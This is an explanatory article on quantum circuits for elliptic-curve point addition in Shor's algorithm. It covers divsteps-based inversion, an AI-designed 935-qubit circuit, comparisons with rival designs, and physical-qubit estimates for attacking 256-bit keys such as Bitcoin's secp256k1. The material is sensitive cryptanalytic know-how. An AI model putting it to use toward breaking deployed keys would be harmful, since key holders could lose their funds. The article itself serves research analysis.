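Modulo 7, dividing by 3 means multiplying by its inverse, 5. Adding two points of an elliptic curve takes one such division. Take the curve y² = x³ + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 7, and its points (3, 3) and (6, 4). The line through them has slope

(4 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 1/3 = 5.

The sum of the two points has x = 5² − 3 − 6 = 16, which leaves remainder 2, and y = 5 × (3 − 2) − 3 = 2. The point (2, 2) is on the curve, because 2² = 4 and 2³ + 3 = 11 leave the same remainder.

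Apart from finding 1/3, this takes only a few multiplications and subtractions. Cryptographic curves commonly use 256-bit primes, for which a schoolbook multiplication needs about 65,000 Toffoli gates. An inversion needs several hundred rounds of adding, subtracting and swapping 256-bit numbers. At four operations per round and about 256 gates per operation, 500 rounds take roughly 500,000 gates before any cleanup.

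Published circuits have the same imbalance. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (Roetteler et al., 2017) identifies inversion as by far the most resource-intensive operation in point addition. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that in a recent design, the two operations that rely on Euclid's algorithm, a division and a multiplication, use 90% of the Toffoli gates. The one remaining squaring uses 9%.

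Inversion can be done without branching, because by a theorem of Fermat the inverse of x modulo a prime p is x^(p−2). For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, the remainder when 3⁵ = 243 is divided by 7. But for the 255-bit prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, a standard way of computing this power takes 254 squarings and 11 multiplications, or about 17 million Toffoli gates by the schoolbook method. A quantum circuit also can't overwrite a number with its square, because x and −x have the same square, so intermediate results would accumulate, at about 256 qubits each.

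### What earlier circuits stored

Even a circuit that can invert a number has to clean up afterwards. Proos and Zalka's *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves*, from 2003, breaks a division into four reversible steps. To divide 4 by 3 modulo 7, it would proceed like this:

| Operation | Numbers held |
|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4 |
| Invert the first number | 5, 4 |
| Multiply the two into a new register | 5, 4, 6 |
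| Undo the inversion | 3, 4, 6 |
| Run a multiplication backwards to clear the 4 | 3, 0, 6 |

The circuit runs Euclid's algorithm once forwards and once backwards. It can run the algorithm backwards only if it can determine which path the forward run took.

Later circuits used Kaliski's version of Euclid's algorithm, which replaces long division with halving and subtraction. Each round has four possible cases, and Häner and colleagues explain in *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) that a quantum circuit has to apply all four, each with its own control. Their circuit always runs 2n rounds for an n-bit number, or 512 rounds for 256 bits. Many inputs finish earlier, and the remaining rounds must then leave the result unchanged.

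Kaliski's method keeps two multipliers alongside the two numbers it is reducing. After each round exactly one multiplier is even, and which one it is shows which of the two numbers the round halved. This doesn't show whether the round also subtracted, but storing one bit per round, 512 in total, is enough to record that.

Schrottenloher's circuit stores the whole path and then puts the record to use. Its version of Euclid's algorithm keeps two numbers, u and v. If v is even, it halves v. If v is odd, it subtracts u from v and halves the result, after first swapping the two if u is larger. Starting from 7 and 3, it goes through

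(7, 3) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0).

*Streaming Regev's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* (2026) would write this path as the word "idia", where i stands for a step with a swap, d for a plain halving and a for a subtraction without a swap. The paper calls such a word a dialog and notes that it holds exactly the information needed to reverse the computation.

Running the word backwards from (1, 0) leads back to (7, 3). Running it backwards from (4, 0) makes every number four times larger, which gives (28, 12), or (0, 5) modulo 7. Since 5 is 3 × 4 modulo 7, this multiplies 4 by 3, and running the word forwards on (0, 5) would divide 5 by 3 to recover the 4. The circuit never needs to write down the inverse of 3. Schrottenloher took this idea from Google's work on DQI decoders, which had used it for polynomials.

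The drawback is the size of the record. The algorithm takes about 1.413n rounds on average, which is 362 for 256 bits, and Schrottenloher's margin for slower inputs brings the total to about 400. Three rounds have 3³ = 27 possible combinations of choices, which fit into five bits, so the record takes about 667 qubits, more than half of the circuit's 1,192. While the circuit replays the record, it also holds two 256-bit numbers, which bring the number of qubits in use to 1,179.

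### The Bernstein–Yang step

Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published divsteps in 2019 to improve security on ordinary computers. If a program's path depends on a secret number, its timing or memory use can reveal that number, and attackers have extracted RSA keys from a greatest-common-divisor routine this way. Divsteps avoids the leak by repeating one simple step a fixed number of times. A quantum circuit also needs a fixed sequence of operations, though for a different reason.

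The step acts on three whole numbers: a counter d, an odd number f, and a number g.

- If d is positive and g is odd, (d, f, g) becomes (1 − d, g, (g − f)/2).
- Otherwise, it becomes (1 + d, f, (g + (g mod 2)f)/2).

Under the second rule, if g is odd, the step adds f to it and halves the sum. If g is even, the step only halves g. So there are three branches, which can be called swap, add and halve.

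To invert a number, the method starts with f as the modulus, g as the number and d as 1, and it ends when g reaches 0. A guide in Debian's source archive has an example that finds the greatest common divisor of 21 and 14. The state (d, f, g) goes from (1, 21, 14) to (2, 21, 7), then (−1, 7, −7), then (0, 7, 0), and the final f, 7, is the greatest common divisor.

The greatest common divisor of a prime and a smaller positive number is always 1, so finding an inverse requires two more numbers that keep track of what the steps have done. In one version, these multipliers, u and v, start at 0 and 1. A swap turns them into 2v and v − u, an add into 2u and u + v, and a halve into 2u and v. Inverting 3 modulo 7 then looks like this:

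| Step | Branch | d | f | g | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | swap | 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | halve | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | swap | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | halve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | swap | 0 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −7 |

After k steps, 2ᵏ × f and 3 × u always leave the same remainder modulo 7. In the last row, these products are −32 and −18, so 3 × 6 equals 32 modulo 7. Since 32 is 2⁵, the circuit has to halve 6 five times to get the inverse of 3. Halving an odd number modulo 7 means adding 7 first, so the successive results are 3, 5, 6, 3 and 5, and the inverse is 5, as expected.

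Divsteps has two advantages for a circuit designer. The choice of branch depends only on the lowest bit of g and the sign of the small counter d. Schrottenloher's version has to compare two large numbers in every round, and saves gates by comparing only their leading 40 to 50 bits. Extra divsteps are also harmless, so the circuit doesn't need a flag to stop it. Once g is 0, each further step leaves f and g unchanged, increases d by 1 and doubles u, and the final halvings undo the doubling.

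However, divsteps takes more steps. The circuit from Claude's search runs 533, compared with about 400 rounds in Schrottenloher's design.

### Three possible pasts

The first step in the example turns (1, 7, 3) into (0, 3, −2). But two other states lead to the same result:

| Previous state | Branch | Calculation of the new g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 7, 3) | swap | (3 − 7)/2 = −2 |
| (−1, 3, −4) | halve | −4/2 = −2 |
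| (−1, 3, −7) | add | (−7 + 3)/2 = −2 |

A circuit that holds only (0, 3, −2) doesn't have enough information to determine which of the three came before. If it took the wrong branch while running backwards to clean up, it would end with the wrong numbers in its registers.

The counter d sometimes reveals which branch the last step took. A swap always leaves d at 0 or below, and an add leaves it at 1 or below, so if d is 2 or more, the last step must have been a halve. In the Debian example, this shows that (2, 21, 7) came from (1, 21, 14). If d is 1, the last step was either an add or a halve. If d is 0 or below, it could have been any of the three.

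The obvious solution is to record every branch. How many qubits this takes at 256 bits depends on how the circuit writes the record:

| Form of the record | Qubits for 533 steps | Qubits for 590 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits per step | 1,066 | 1,180 |
| Three steps packed into five bits | about 890 | about 985 |
| One bit per step: was g odd? | 533 | 590 |

The 590 steps in the last column are the proven maximum for any input. Storing one bit per step, which records whether g was odd or even, is enough in principle, because d starts at a known value and these bits then determine every branch. But to undo a single step, the circuit may have to recompute d from the start of the list, which takes extra gates.

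Storing even the shortest of these records next to two 256-bit numbers, the arrangement in Schrottenloher's circuit, would take 1,045 qubits. Claude's circuit performs the entire point addition with 935. Keeping a full record in this arrangement would therefore have lost the qubit savings, and divsteps would still have needed more steps than rival methods.

Such a record is also wasteful. The 256-bit number to be inverted and the known modulus together determine every branch, so a record of 533 bits or more must repeat itself or repeat information that the circuit holds elsewhere.

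### Reading a branch from the numbers that remain

Claude's design uses this redundancy. According to the documentation of the design that 林 describes, the circuit works out some of the earlier branches from values it has kept. Because this recovery takes operations of its own, the circuit recovers the branches that need few operations and records those that need more. Gu and colleagues credit this different way of handling reversibility with making divsteps viable.

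The multipliers in the worked example are enough to show how a branch can be recovered. The rule below follows from the definition of the step and illustrates the principle, but it is not Claude's formula.

At the start, u is even and v is odd, and every branch preserves this. A swap sets u to twice the old v. Since the old v is odd, the new u leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The other two branches double u, which is already even, so the new u is a multiple of 4. A circuit that has kept u can therefore detect a swap from a single bit.

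In the example, u is 2 after the first step, so that step was a swap. Of the three possible previous states, the right one is therefore (1, 7, 3), and the circuit didn't have to store anything to identify it. The rule also holds for the other steps. The u column reads 2, 4, 2, 4, −6, and the swaps are the first, third and fifth steps.

Telling an add from a halve is harder. After the second step, the state is (1, 3, −1) with u = 4 and v = 1. Because u is a multiple of 4, the step was not a swap, but it could have been a halve from (0, 3, −2) or an add from (0, 3, −5). Both give u = 2 for the earlier state, and both satisfy the relation f × v − g × u = 7, which holds in every row of the table. They differ only one step further back, where the halve leads to the correct starting state, (1, 7, 3), and the add leads to (1, 13, 3), which is wrong because the modulus is 7.

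The numbers in the circuit determine the answer, but finding it this way means following a wrong path until it fails. That is far too much work over hundreds of steps, so if this were the only rule, it would be better to store a bit.

It would need such a bit only for steps that begin with d at 0 or below, because the counter and the value of u determine the bits for the other steps. If g is odd or even at random with equal probability, half of all steps begin this way, and the record would shrink from 533 bits to about 267 on average.

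That figure leaves out the qubits needed to keep u, although f and g free some as they shrink. It also doesn't account for where bits are needed, which varies from input to input, so a compact record would have to grow at different rates for different parts of the superposition. Schrottenloher had the same problem with an earlier design that added history bits to a queue. Moving the bits into place took many gates, and the queue needed spare room for its varying length. The newer circuit therefore packs a fixed number of bits for every three rounds, even though this makes the record longer.

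### From small cases to a proof

As Antipov reports, Claude's first recovery rules held only for small examples.

It is easy to find such a false rule in the example above. There, d is 0 after every swap and 1 after every halve, which suggests that a circuit could recognize swaps from d alone. The same rule holds when 1 is inverted modulo 7. Inverting 5 modulo 7 breaks it:

(1, 7, 5) → (0, 5, −1) → (1, 5, 2) → (2, 5, 1) → (−1, 1, −2) → (0, 1, −1) → (1, 1, 0).

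The second-to-last state has d = 0, but the step before it was a halving step. The rule had worked on small numbers only because they finish in a few steps, so the counter never moved far from 0. Many situations that are common at 256 bits never occur with small numbers.

The rule for u is different, because the argument about odd and even numbers applies to inputs of every size. In the last example, u goes through 2, 4, 8, 6, 12 and 24, and the two values that are not multiples of 4 (2 and 6) mark the two swaps.

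Claude found its own formula by algebra too, and tested it numerically before writing the Lean proof. Testing first makes sense because a few random inputs will usually reveal an algebra mistake, and formalizing a false statement wastes time.

### Why the search produced a family of designs

A designer can choose whether the circuit records or recovers each kind of branch. Recording a branch takes more qubits but fewer gates than recovering it, so the search ended with several designs.

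The product of the qubit and Toffoli counts gives a rough limit on how many gates are worth adding to save a qubit. For the circuit with 935 qubits and 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, removing one qubit from the peak lowers the product as long as it adds fewer than about 4,290 gates. If a point addition goes through the Euclidean steps four times, as in Schrottenloher's design (forwards and backwards for the division, and again for the multiplication), recovering a branch could use up to about 1,070 gates each time, provided that it frees a qubit at the peak.

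That limit is generous. Reading one bit of u takes hardly any gates, and comparing two 256-bit numbers takes 256 to 512, depending on the method. Even a recovery rule that needs a full comparison could therefore be worthwhile, but one that has to undo and repeat several complete steps probably would not be.

A designer with qubits to spare would record everything instead, because that takes the fewest gates, and would not need the recovery rules.

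Other researchers have also found several ways to build circuits for this attack. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, compare constructions that save gates, constructions that compress the algorithm, and constructions that let several numbers share a register. They conclude that none is best in both space and time. The compact design in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) uses little more than 3n qubits, or just over 768 at 256 bits. It runs Euclid's algorithm forwards and then uncomputes it.

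Claude's family is distinctive because its designs share one architecture. A designer can move from one to another by changing which branches the circuit records, without replacing the inversion method.

### Is it the first reversible divsteps circuit?

Earlier quantum circuits also used divsteps. *New Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Binary Elliptic Curves* (2023) uses Bernstein and Yang's method for inversion, following a 2020 circuit that did the same. Both circuits use the method to reduce the number of temporary qubits.

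Those circuits work over binary fields, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1. Adding these polynomials produces no carries, so CNOT gates are enough for an uncontrolled addition. Adding whole numbers modulo a large prime does produce carries, and divsteps also involves signs, so every addition needs many Toffoli gates. The curve that secures Bitcoin and the curve in the team's point-addition task are both over prime fields.

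In keeping with this history, Gu and colleagues call Claude's circuit a new reversible architecture for inversion over prime fields, and they describe divsteps as previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic. "Impractical" is the right word, because any classical algorithm can be made reversible by storing every choice it makes. A reversible divsteps circuit over a prime field was therefore always possible with enough space to store those choices, and being the first to write one down would be a small achievement.

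Reading a branch from a number that the circuit has kept is not new either. In Kaliski's method, the even multiplier already makes the branch easy to identify. In the version of divsteps above, one multiplier is always even and the other always odd, so the same test gives no information, and a designer has to look for a less obvious relation.

Some evidence suggests that specialists had looked at the alternatives and not found a better one. Häner and colleagues, writing the year after Bernstein and Yang's paper appeared, considered several approaches to inversion and kept the Kaliski circuit. Schrottenloher's 2026 design also uses a different version of Euclid's algorithm. Neither shows that its designers tried and failed to recover divsteps branches, but a good way to do so was evidently not widely known.

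The new parts are therefore the particular recovery rules and their use alongside a partial record. Whether this combination made divsteps practical, and not just possible, depends on how the resulting circuit's gate and qubit counts compare with those of the best rival circuits.

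## Does the elliptic-curve circuit really need 17 times fewer Toffoli gates?

It does compared with one other design, which was meant to use as few qubits as possible. Claude's circuit performs a point addition on a 256-bit curve with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits. The July 2026 preprint *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, by Han Luo and colleagues, describes a circuit that needs 70.29 million Toffoli gates and 835 qubits for the same operation. Claude's circuit has about 17 times fewer gates and 12% more qubits. But a design that Schrottenloher published a month before Luo's preprint needs fewer than half as many gates as Claude's.

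### What point addition does in Shor's algorithm

An elliptic curve over a prime field consists of the pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7 modulo a prime. With the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 4,294,968,273, this is secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. Two different points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) usually add up to a third, (x₃, y₃):

λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂

y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁

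On the small curve from the previous section, y² = x³ + 3 modulo 7, starting at P = (1, 2) and repeatedly adding P gives 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (2, 2), 4P = (4, 5) and 5P = (3, 3). The first step needs a different formula for λ because it adds a point to itself. The curve has 12 points and a zero element, and the sequence repeats after 13 steps.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number k and the public key is the point Q = kP. If k is 5, Q is (3, 3). Anyone can find the 5 on this curve by counting, but the system is secure only if an ordinary computer can't feasibly find k on a 256-bit curve.

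Shor's algorithm finds k by looking for a repeating pattern. It puts two numbers, u and v, into a superposition of all their possible values and computes the point uP + vQ. Since Q is 5P in the example, that point is (u + 5v)P. Raising v by 1 and lowering u by 5 therefore leaves the point unchanged. For instance, u = 5, v = 0 and u = 0, v = 1 both give (3, 3). A quantum Fourier transform then uses interference to bring out the pattern, and an ordinary computer works out k from the measurement. According to Schrottenloher, one run is enough more than half the time.

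Almost all the work is in computing uP + vQ. The circuit builds up this point in two registers by adding known multiples of P and Q. Here is how Schrottenloher's sequence of operations adds P to 2P on the small curve:

| Operation, modulo 7 | x register | y register |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 2P | 6 | 3 |
| Subtract the coordinates of P, 1 and 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Divide y by x | 5 | 3 |
| Add 3 × 1 to x, then subtract y² | 6 | 3 |
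| Multiply y by x | 6 | 4 |
| Change the sign of x | 1 | 4 |
| Add 1 to x and subtract 2 from y | 2 | 2 |

The registers end up holding 3P. After the division, the y register holds the slope λ, which the later multiplication turns into a value the circuit needs anyway. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the slope therefore needs no separate uncomputation.

### Why an attack needs 28 additions

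For a 256-bit curve, u and v have 512 bits between them. Handling one bit at a time would take 512 additions. It is more efficient to take 16 bits at once, use them to look up one of 65,536 precomputed points, and add that point, which takes 32 additions. The first is unnecessary because the running total is still zero, so the circuit can load the looked-up point directly. An attacker can also drop the last three by doing more classical computing afterwards, leaving 28.

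Each addition uses the looked-up coordinates at three separate points. Schrottenloher's circuit loads them each time and clears them straight after use to free their qubits. The three lookups take 3 × 65,536 = 196,608 Toffoli gates, equal to about 5% of the Toffoli gates in Claude's circuit. The circuit also avoids using 512 qubits for the numbers u and v by handling 16 bits at a time, measuring them, and reusing the same qubits for the next 16.

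The peak qubit count of one addition is therefore close to the number of logical qubits that the whole attack needs, as the quantum-security site PostQuantum explains. The Toffoli count of one addition, by contrast, has to be multiplied by 28. If Claude's figure leaves out the lookups, as Schrottenloher's does, an attack with Claude's circuit takes

28 × (4,006,673 + 196,608) ≈ 118 million

A complete attack using Claude Mythos 5's circuit needs about 118 million Toffoli gates and about 951 qubits. With Luo's circuit, which has less free space and so needs five lookups per addition, the attack needs 1.98 billion Toffoli gates. That is 16.8 times as many, so the 17-fold figure also holds for the complete attack.

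### Why the 835-qubit circuit needs so many gates

Luo and colleagues state that they worked only on reducing the number of qubits and did not explore the trade-off with gates. Their inversion uses Euclid's algorithm, in which the remainders get shorter as the multipliers get longer. This lets a remainder and a multiplier share one register, an idea from Proos and Zalka. Sharing saves hundreds of qubits, but the boundary between the two numbers moves as the algorithm runs, and its position depends on the input.

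A quantum circuit has to handle every possible boundary in superposition. Luo's circuit scans along the register and switches the arithmetic on or off at each position. Subtracting this way takes about 11 Toffoli gates per position, while an ordinary adder needs one or two per bit, depending on how many spare qubits it has.

One forward inversion takes 15.35 million gates, nearly four times as many as Claude's entire point addition. The circuit runs the inversion four times, twice forwards and twice backwards, and these runs account for 87% of its gates.

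The circuit saves another 256 qubits during division. It inverts x, writes y/x into a new register, and measures the old y to free its register for the backward inversion. That measurement leaves unwanted signs, so the circuit later recomputes y, corrects the signs, and clears y again. Each division therefore uses three multiplications instead of two.

Some of the extra gates in Luo's circuit also make it more reliable. The circuit is exact and runs enough steps for the worst possible input, whereas Claude's may fail on a small fraction of inputs. According to PostQuantum's *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026), Craig Gidney of Google had expected 100 times more Toffoli gates and was struck that Luo's team managed without approximations. Allowing a few failures would probably lower Luo's count of 70 million Toffoli gates and therefore reduce the 17-fold difference.

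The baseline has also changed. An earlier version of Luo's preprint gave about 1.66 billion gates for a full attack, which the authors revised to 1.98 billion after a reader pointed out an inconsistency. The earlier total corresponds to about 59 million gates per addition. Compared with that figure, the same Claude circuit would have been an improvement of less than 15-fold.

### Against Schrottenloher's circuits

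Schrottenloher's circuit with the fewest gates uses about 1.86 million Toffoli gates and 1,446 qubits. Claude's uses 35% fewer qubits but 2.15 times as many Toffoli gates. Multiplying gates by qubits gives 2.70 billion for Schrottenloher's circuit, 3.75 billion for Claude's and 58.7 billion for Luo's.

By the score that the search was trying to lower, Claude's circuit is almost 16 times better than Luo's but 39% worse than Schrottenloher's. Gu and colleagues have good reason to claim a better trade-off for this task rather than a single factor of improvement, because the choice of baseline would determine whether there is an improvement and how large it is.

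An even weaker baseline would be a 2026 design by Chevignard and colleagues, which PostQuantum lists as needing 1,193 qubits and about 275 billion Toffoli gates per run. An attack with Claude's circuit uses fewer qubits and over 2,000 times fewer gates, but nobody choosing a circuit today would start from that design.

Schrottenloher also published a version with 1,192 qubits, which is a closer match for Claude's. It has 254 fewer qubits than the other version because it uses an adder that needs less temporary space, at the price of more gates. Lining up the designs by size shows how quickly further qubit savings become expensive:

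| Change of design | Qubits saved | Toffoli gates added | Gates added per qubit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrottenloher's 1,446 to Schrottenloher's 1,192 | 254 | 0.53 million | 2,100 |
| Schrottenloher's 1,192 to Claude's 935 | 257 | 1.61 million | 6,300 |
| Claude's 935 to Luo's 835 | 100 | 66.3 million | 663,000 |

Saving each of the last 100 qubits takes about a hundred times as many extra Toffoli gates as saving each of the 257 before them. Most of the 17-fold difference comes from this steep rise at the low-qubit end. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits can't run either of Schrottenloher's circuits. If Luo's design were the only alternative, Claude's would need 17 times fewer Toffoli gates on that machine. With 1,500 logical qubits, Schrottenloher's design would be a better choice than Claude's.

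### Google's hidden circuits and the ecdsa.fail record

In March 2026, a Google team announced two point-addition circuits for secp256k1, one with 1,175 qubits and about 2.69 million Toffoli gates, the other with 1,425 qubits and about 2.10 million. The team kept the designs secret because they could be used in attacks, according to PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Instead, it published zero-knowledge proofs, which let readers verify, without seeing the circuit, that one with the stated counts exists and passes the tests.

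Gidney, one of the team, later revealed on a blog that the step that uses the most resources in these circuits is a multiplication, and that the team's paper on DQI had already described a way to do it with fewer qubits. Schrottenloher built on that paper and came within about 1.5% of Google's qubit counts with 6.5% to 10% fewer gates (or slightly more, for the smaller circuit). Schrottenloher's circuits are public, so they are the more useful comparison.

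Others then took Google's numbers as a target, including entrants in ecdsa.fail, Eigen Labs' point-addition contest. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026), published on October 14, one day before the preprint on Claude's circuits, reported an entry with 893 qubits that stays within Google's published Toffoli bound. The higher of Google's two counts is 2.69 million Toffoli gates. On these figures, the entry needs 42 fewer qubits and at least 32% fewer Toffoli gates than Claude's circuit.

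The contest entry also removes most of the case for the 17-fold figure. It fits on the machine with 1,000 logical qubits and needs at most 2.69 million Toffoli gates, so the machine's owner no longer has to choose between Claude's circuit, which needs 4 million, and Luo's, which needs 70 million.

Gamble and Roetteler (2026), of the quantum-computer maker IonQ, reduced the gate count instead. They optimized Schrottenloher's circuits and estimate that a full attack would take 1,450 qubits and about 40 million Toffoli gates, about a third as many gates as an attack with Claude's circuit would need.

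The table compares these designs. The figures for a single addition exclude the lookups, but the last column includes them. The totals for Claude's circuit and the ecdsa.fail entry assume 28 additions with three lookups each.

| Design | Qubits for one addition | Toffoli gates for one addition | Combined cost | Toffoli gates for a full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 70.29 million | 58.7 billion | 1,977 million |
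| ecdsa.fail entry | 893 | at most 2.69 million | at most 2.40 billion | at most 81 million |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.75 billion | 118 million |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.69 million | 3.16 billion | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits, any prime | 1,192 | 3.60 million | 4.29 billion | 106 million |
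| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion | 58 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates, any prime | 1,446 | 2.81 million | 4.06 billion | 84 million |
| Gamble and Roetteler | about 1,450 (full attack) | – | – | 40 million |

### Are the counts comparable?

Small differences in what each count includes don't change the circuits' ranking much. Counting the lookups for one circuit but not another shifts the result by 5% to 10%. The 16 qubits that hold the current part of u or v are fewer than the 42-qubit gap between the ecdsa.fail entry and Claude's circuit. PostQuantum notes that it is unclear whether Luo's 835 qubits include all 16, but a few more would hardly affect that comparison.

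The errors each circuit is permitted to make matter more in principle. If the errors in 28 additions are unrelated, a failure rate of 0.02% in each could change the probability of a successful run by up to about 15 percentage points. But Schrottenloher's and Google's circuits each passed 10,000 random tests, which supports about the same limit on the failure rate as the rule for Claude's circuit, so neither side has an obvious advantage.

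The ecdsa.fail entry calls for more caution, because Crichigno and Flammia found circuits in that contest that were tuned to the test inputs. Running the entry on new random inputs would show whether it was tuned too. The counts also don't show whether a person or an AI agent designed it, so its lead over Claude's circuit isn't evidence that people are still better at designing these circuits.

The choice of prime could change the ranking. The prime of secp256k1 is slightly smaller than 2²⁵⁶, and Schrottenloher exploits this. When a sum overflows 256 bits, the circuit can drop the top bit and add a 33-bit constant instead of subtracting a full 256-bit number. This shortcut removes about a third of the Toffoli gates without changing the number of qubits. The rows marked "any prime" are for circuits that don't use it.

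If Claude's circuit uses such a shortcut, the ranking in the table stands. If it works for any prime, it should be compared with Schrottenloher's general circuits, and it has the lowest combined figure of the three, at 3.75 billion against 4.06 and 4.29 billion. Adapting Claude's circuit to secp256k1 might then save a similar share of its gates, leaving about 2.7 million, close to the upper limit for the ecdsa.fail entry. That entry would still need 42 fewer qubits, but it might no longer need fewer gates.

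The same question applies to the 17-fold figure, because Luo's circuit works for any prime. If Claude's circuit relies on the special form of one prime, part of its advantage over Luo's comes from solving an easier problem.

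## What do the savings mean for a real quantum computer?

Nobody has run any of the eight circuits on a quantum computer. The savings are in the numbers of logical qubits and Toffoli gates. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a preprint on circuits for error correction, notes that the team left fault tolerance for later. To run the circuits, an engineer would have to choose an error-correcting code, a way to perform Toffoli gates on encoded qubits, and a type of hardware. These choices can change the number of physical qubits by a factor of about 100 and the running time by a factor of 1,000.

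### From logical to physical qubits

In the surface code, a logical qubit is a square patch of physical qubits. About half of them hold data, and the rest repeatedly check their neighbours for errors. One round of checks is a cycle, which takes about a microsecond (µs) on superconducting hardware. The code distance, d, is the width of the patch in data qubits. A patch has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, so a logical qubit uses 17 physical qubits at distance 3 and 1,249 at distance 25.

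A larger patch is safer because more errors have to coincide to corrupt it. If each physical operation fails with probability p, a common rule of thumb for the chance that a logical qubit fails in one cycle is

0.1 × (p/0.01)^((d+1)/2).

At p = 0.1%, raising the distance by 2 makes failures ten times rarer, but when p is above 1%, a larger patch makes them more common. The required distance depends on how long the calculation runs, so the Toffoli count affects the size of the machine as well as the running time.

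### Magic states

The surface code has no direct way to perform a Toffoli gate. Instead, the machine prepares three extra logical qubits in a particular entangled state, called a magic state, which the gate uses up. The machine entangles the magic state with the three qubits of the calculation, measures, and applies easy corrections that depend on the results. Any error in the magic state would pass into the calculation, so a part of the machine called a factory makes rough copies, tests them and keeps only those that pass.

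Gidney and Fowler's *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation* describes a factory that covers an area of 12d by 6d, where d is the code distance, and produces one |CCZ⟩ state every 5.5d cycles. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, about one in 10 billion of these states is bad. Claude's point addition needs 4 million, so the chance that any of them is bad is about 0.04%.

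The ordinary computer that interprets the measurements also limits speed, because it has to work out which corrections to apply before the next dependent Toffoli gate can finish. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto et al., 2026) calls a cycle of 1 µs and a reaction time of 10 µs the standard assumptions. At that reaction time, if every gate has to wait for the one before it, the machine can't perform more than 100,000 Toffoli gates per second, however many factories it has.

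### An estimate for the 935-qubit circuit

One example is Claude's point-addition circuit, with 935 qubits and 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, running on a superconducting machine with p = 0.1%, surface-code patches and one factory. The example assumes that the machine performs the Toffoli gates one at a time and that paths between the patches take up half as much space as the patches themselves.

At distance 25, the factory takes 137.5 µs per state, so the addition takes 551 seconds, or about 9 minutes. In that time, 935 logical qubits each go through 551 million cycles, so there are about 5 × 10¹¹ opportunities for a failure. Each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ under the rule of thumb, so the whole run fails about 0.5% of the time. Distance 23 would raise that to about 5%.

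The patches take 935 × 1,250 ≈ 1.17 million physical qubits, the paths 0.58 million, and the factory 90,000, for a total of about 1.84 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different machines:

| Assumption changed | Physical qubits | Time for one addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 million | 9 minutes |
| 14 factories instead of one | 3.0 million | 40 seconds |
| Physical errors ten times rarer, distance 13 | 0.5 million | 5 minutes |
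| Cycle of 1 millisecond, as on a slow machine | 1.84 million | 6.4 days |

With 14 factories, the reaction time limits the calculation's speed, and the factories take up 42% of the machine. They don't shrink when the calculation stores fewer logical qubits. Ivezic examines a claim that the 893-qubit entry in the ecdsa.fail contest cuts physical qubits by 25%. The entry uses 24% fewer logical qubits than Google's smaller circuit, but on the 14-factory machine, a 24% cut in patches and paths would make the whole machine only about 14% smaller.

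One point addition can't break a key by itself. A full attack on a 256-bit key would take 28 additions and table lookups, require distance 27 and about 2.2 million physical qubits, and run for almost five hours with one factory.

### How the answer changes with the code and the hardware

The estimate above uses a plain design from before 2020, and newer designs are several times smaller. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by the Google team behind the secret point-addition circuits, estimates that a full attack with 1,200 or 1,450 logical qubits would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. It also assumes superconducting hardware with p = 0.1%. That is at most 345 to 417 physical qubits per logical qubit, including factories. At the same ratio, Claude's circuit would fit on roughly 320,000 to 390,000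 physical qubits.

Estimates for breaking 2048-bit RSA show how much improvements outside the circuit can save. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an older design that needs about 6,200 logical and 20 million physical qubits with Gidney's 2025 design, which needs 1,435 logical and under a million physical qubits. The logical count fell by a factor of 4.3 and the physical count by a factor of more than 20. Much of the larger drop in physical qubits came from a denser way of encoding qubits and from magic-state cultivation, which produces good magic states in a much smaller space.

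Other codes could save far more. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports on a code from Caltech and the company Oratomic that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. Five blocks of this code would hold all 935 qubits of Claude's circuit in 4,875 data qubits, compared with about 584,000 for distance-25 patches. Neither count includes check qubits or factories. The evidence for the code so far comes from simulation. Codes of this kind also need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat superconducting chip.

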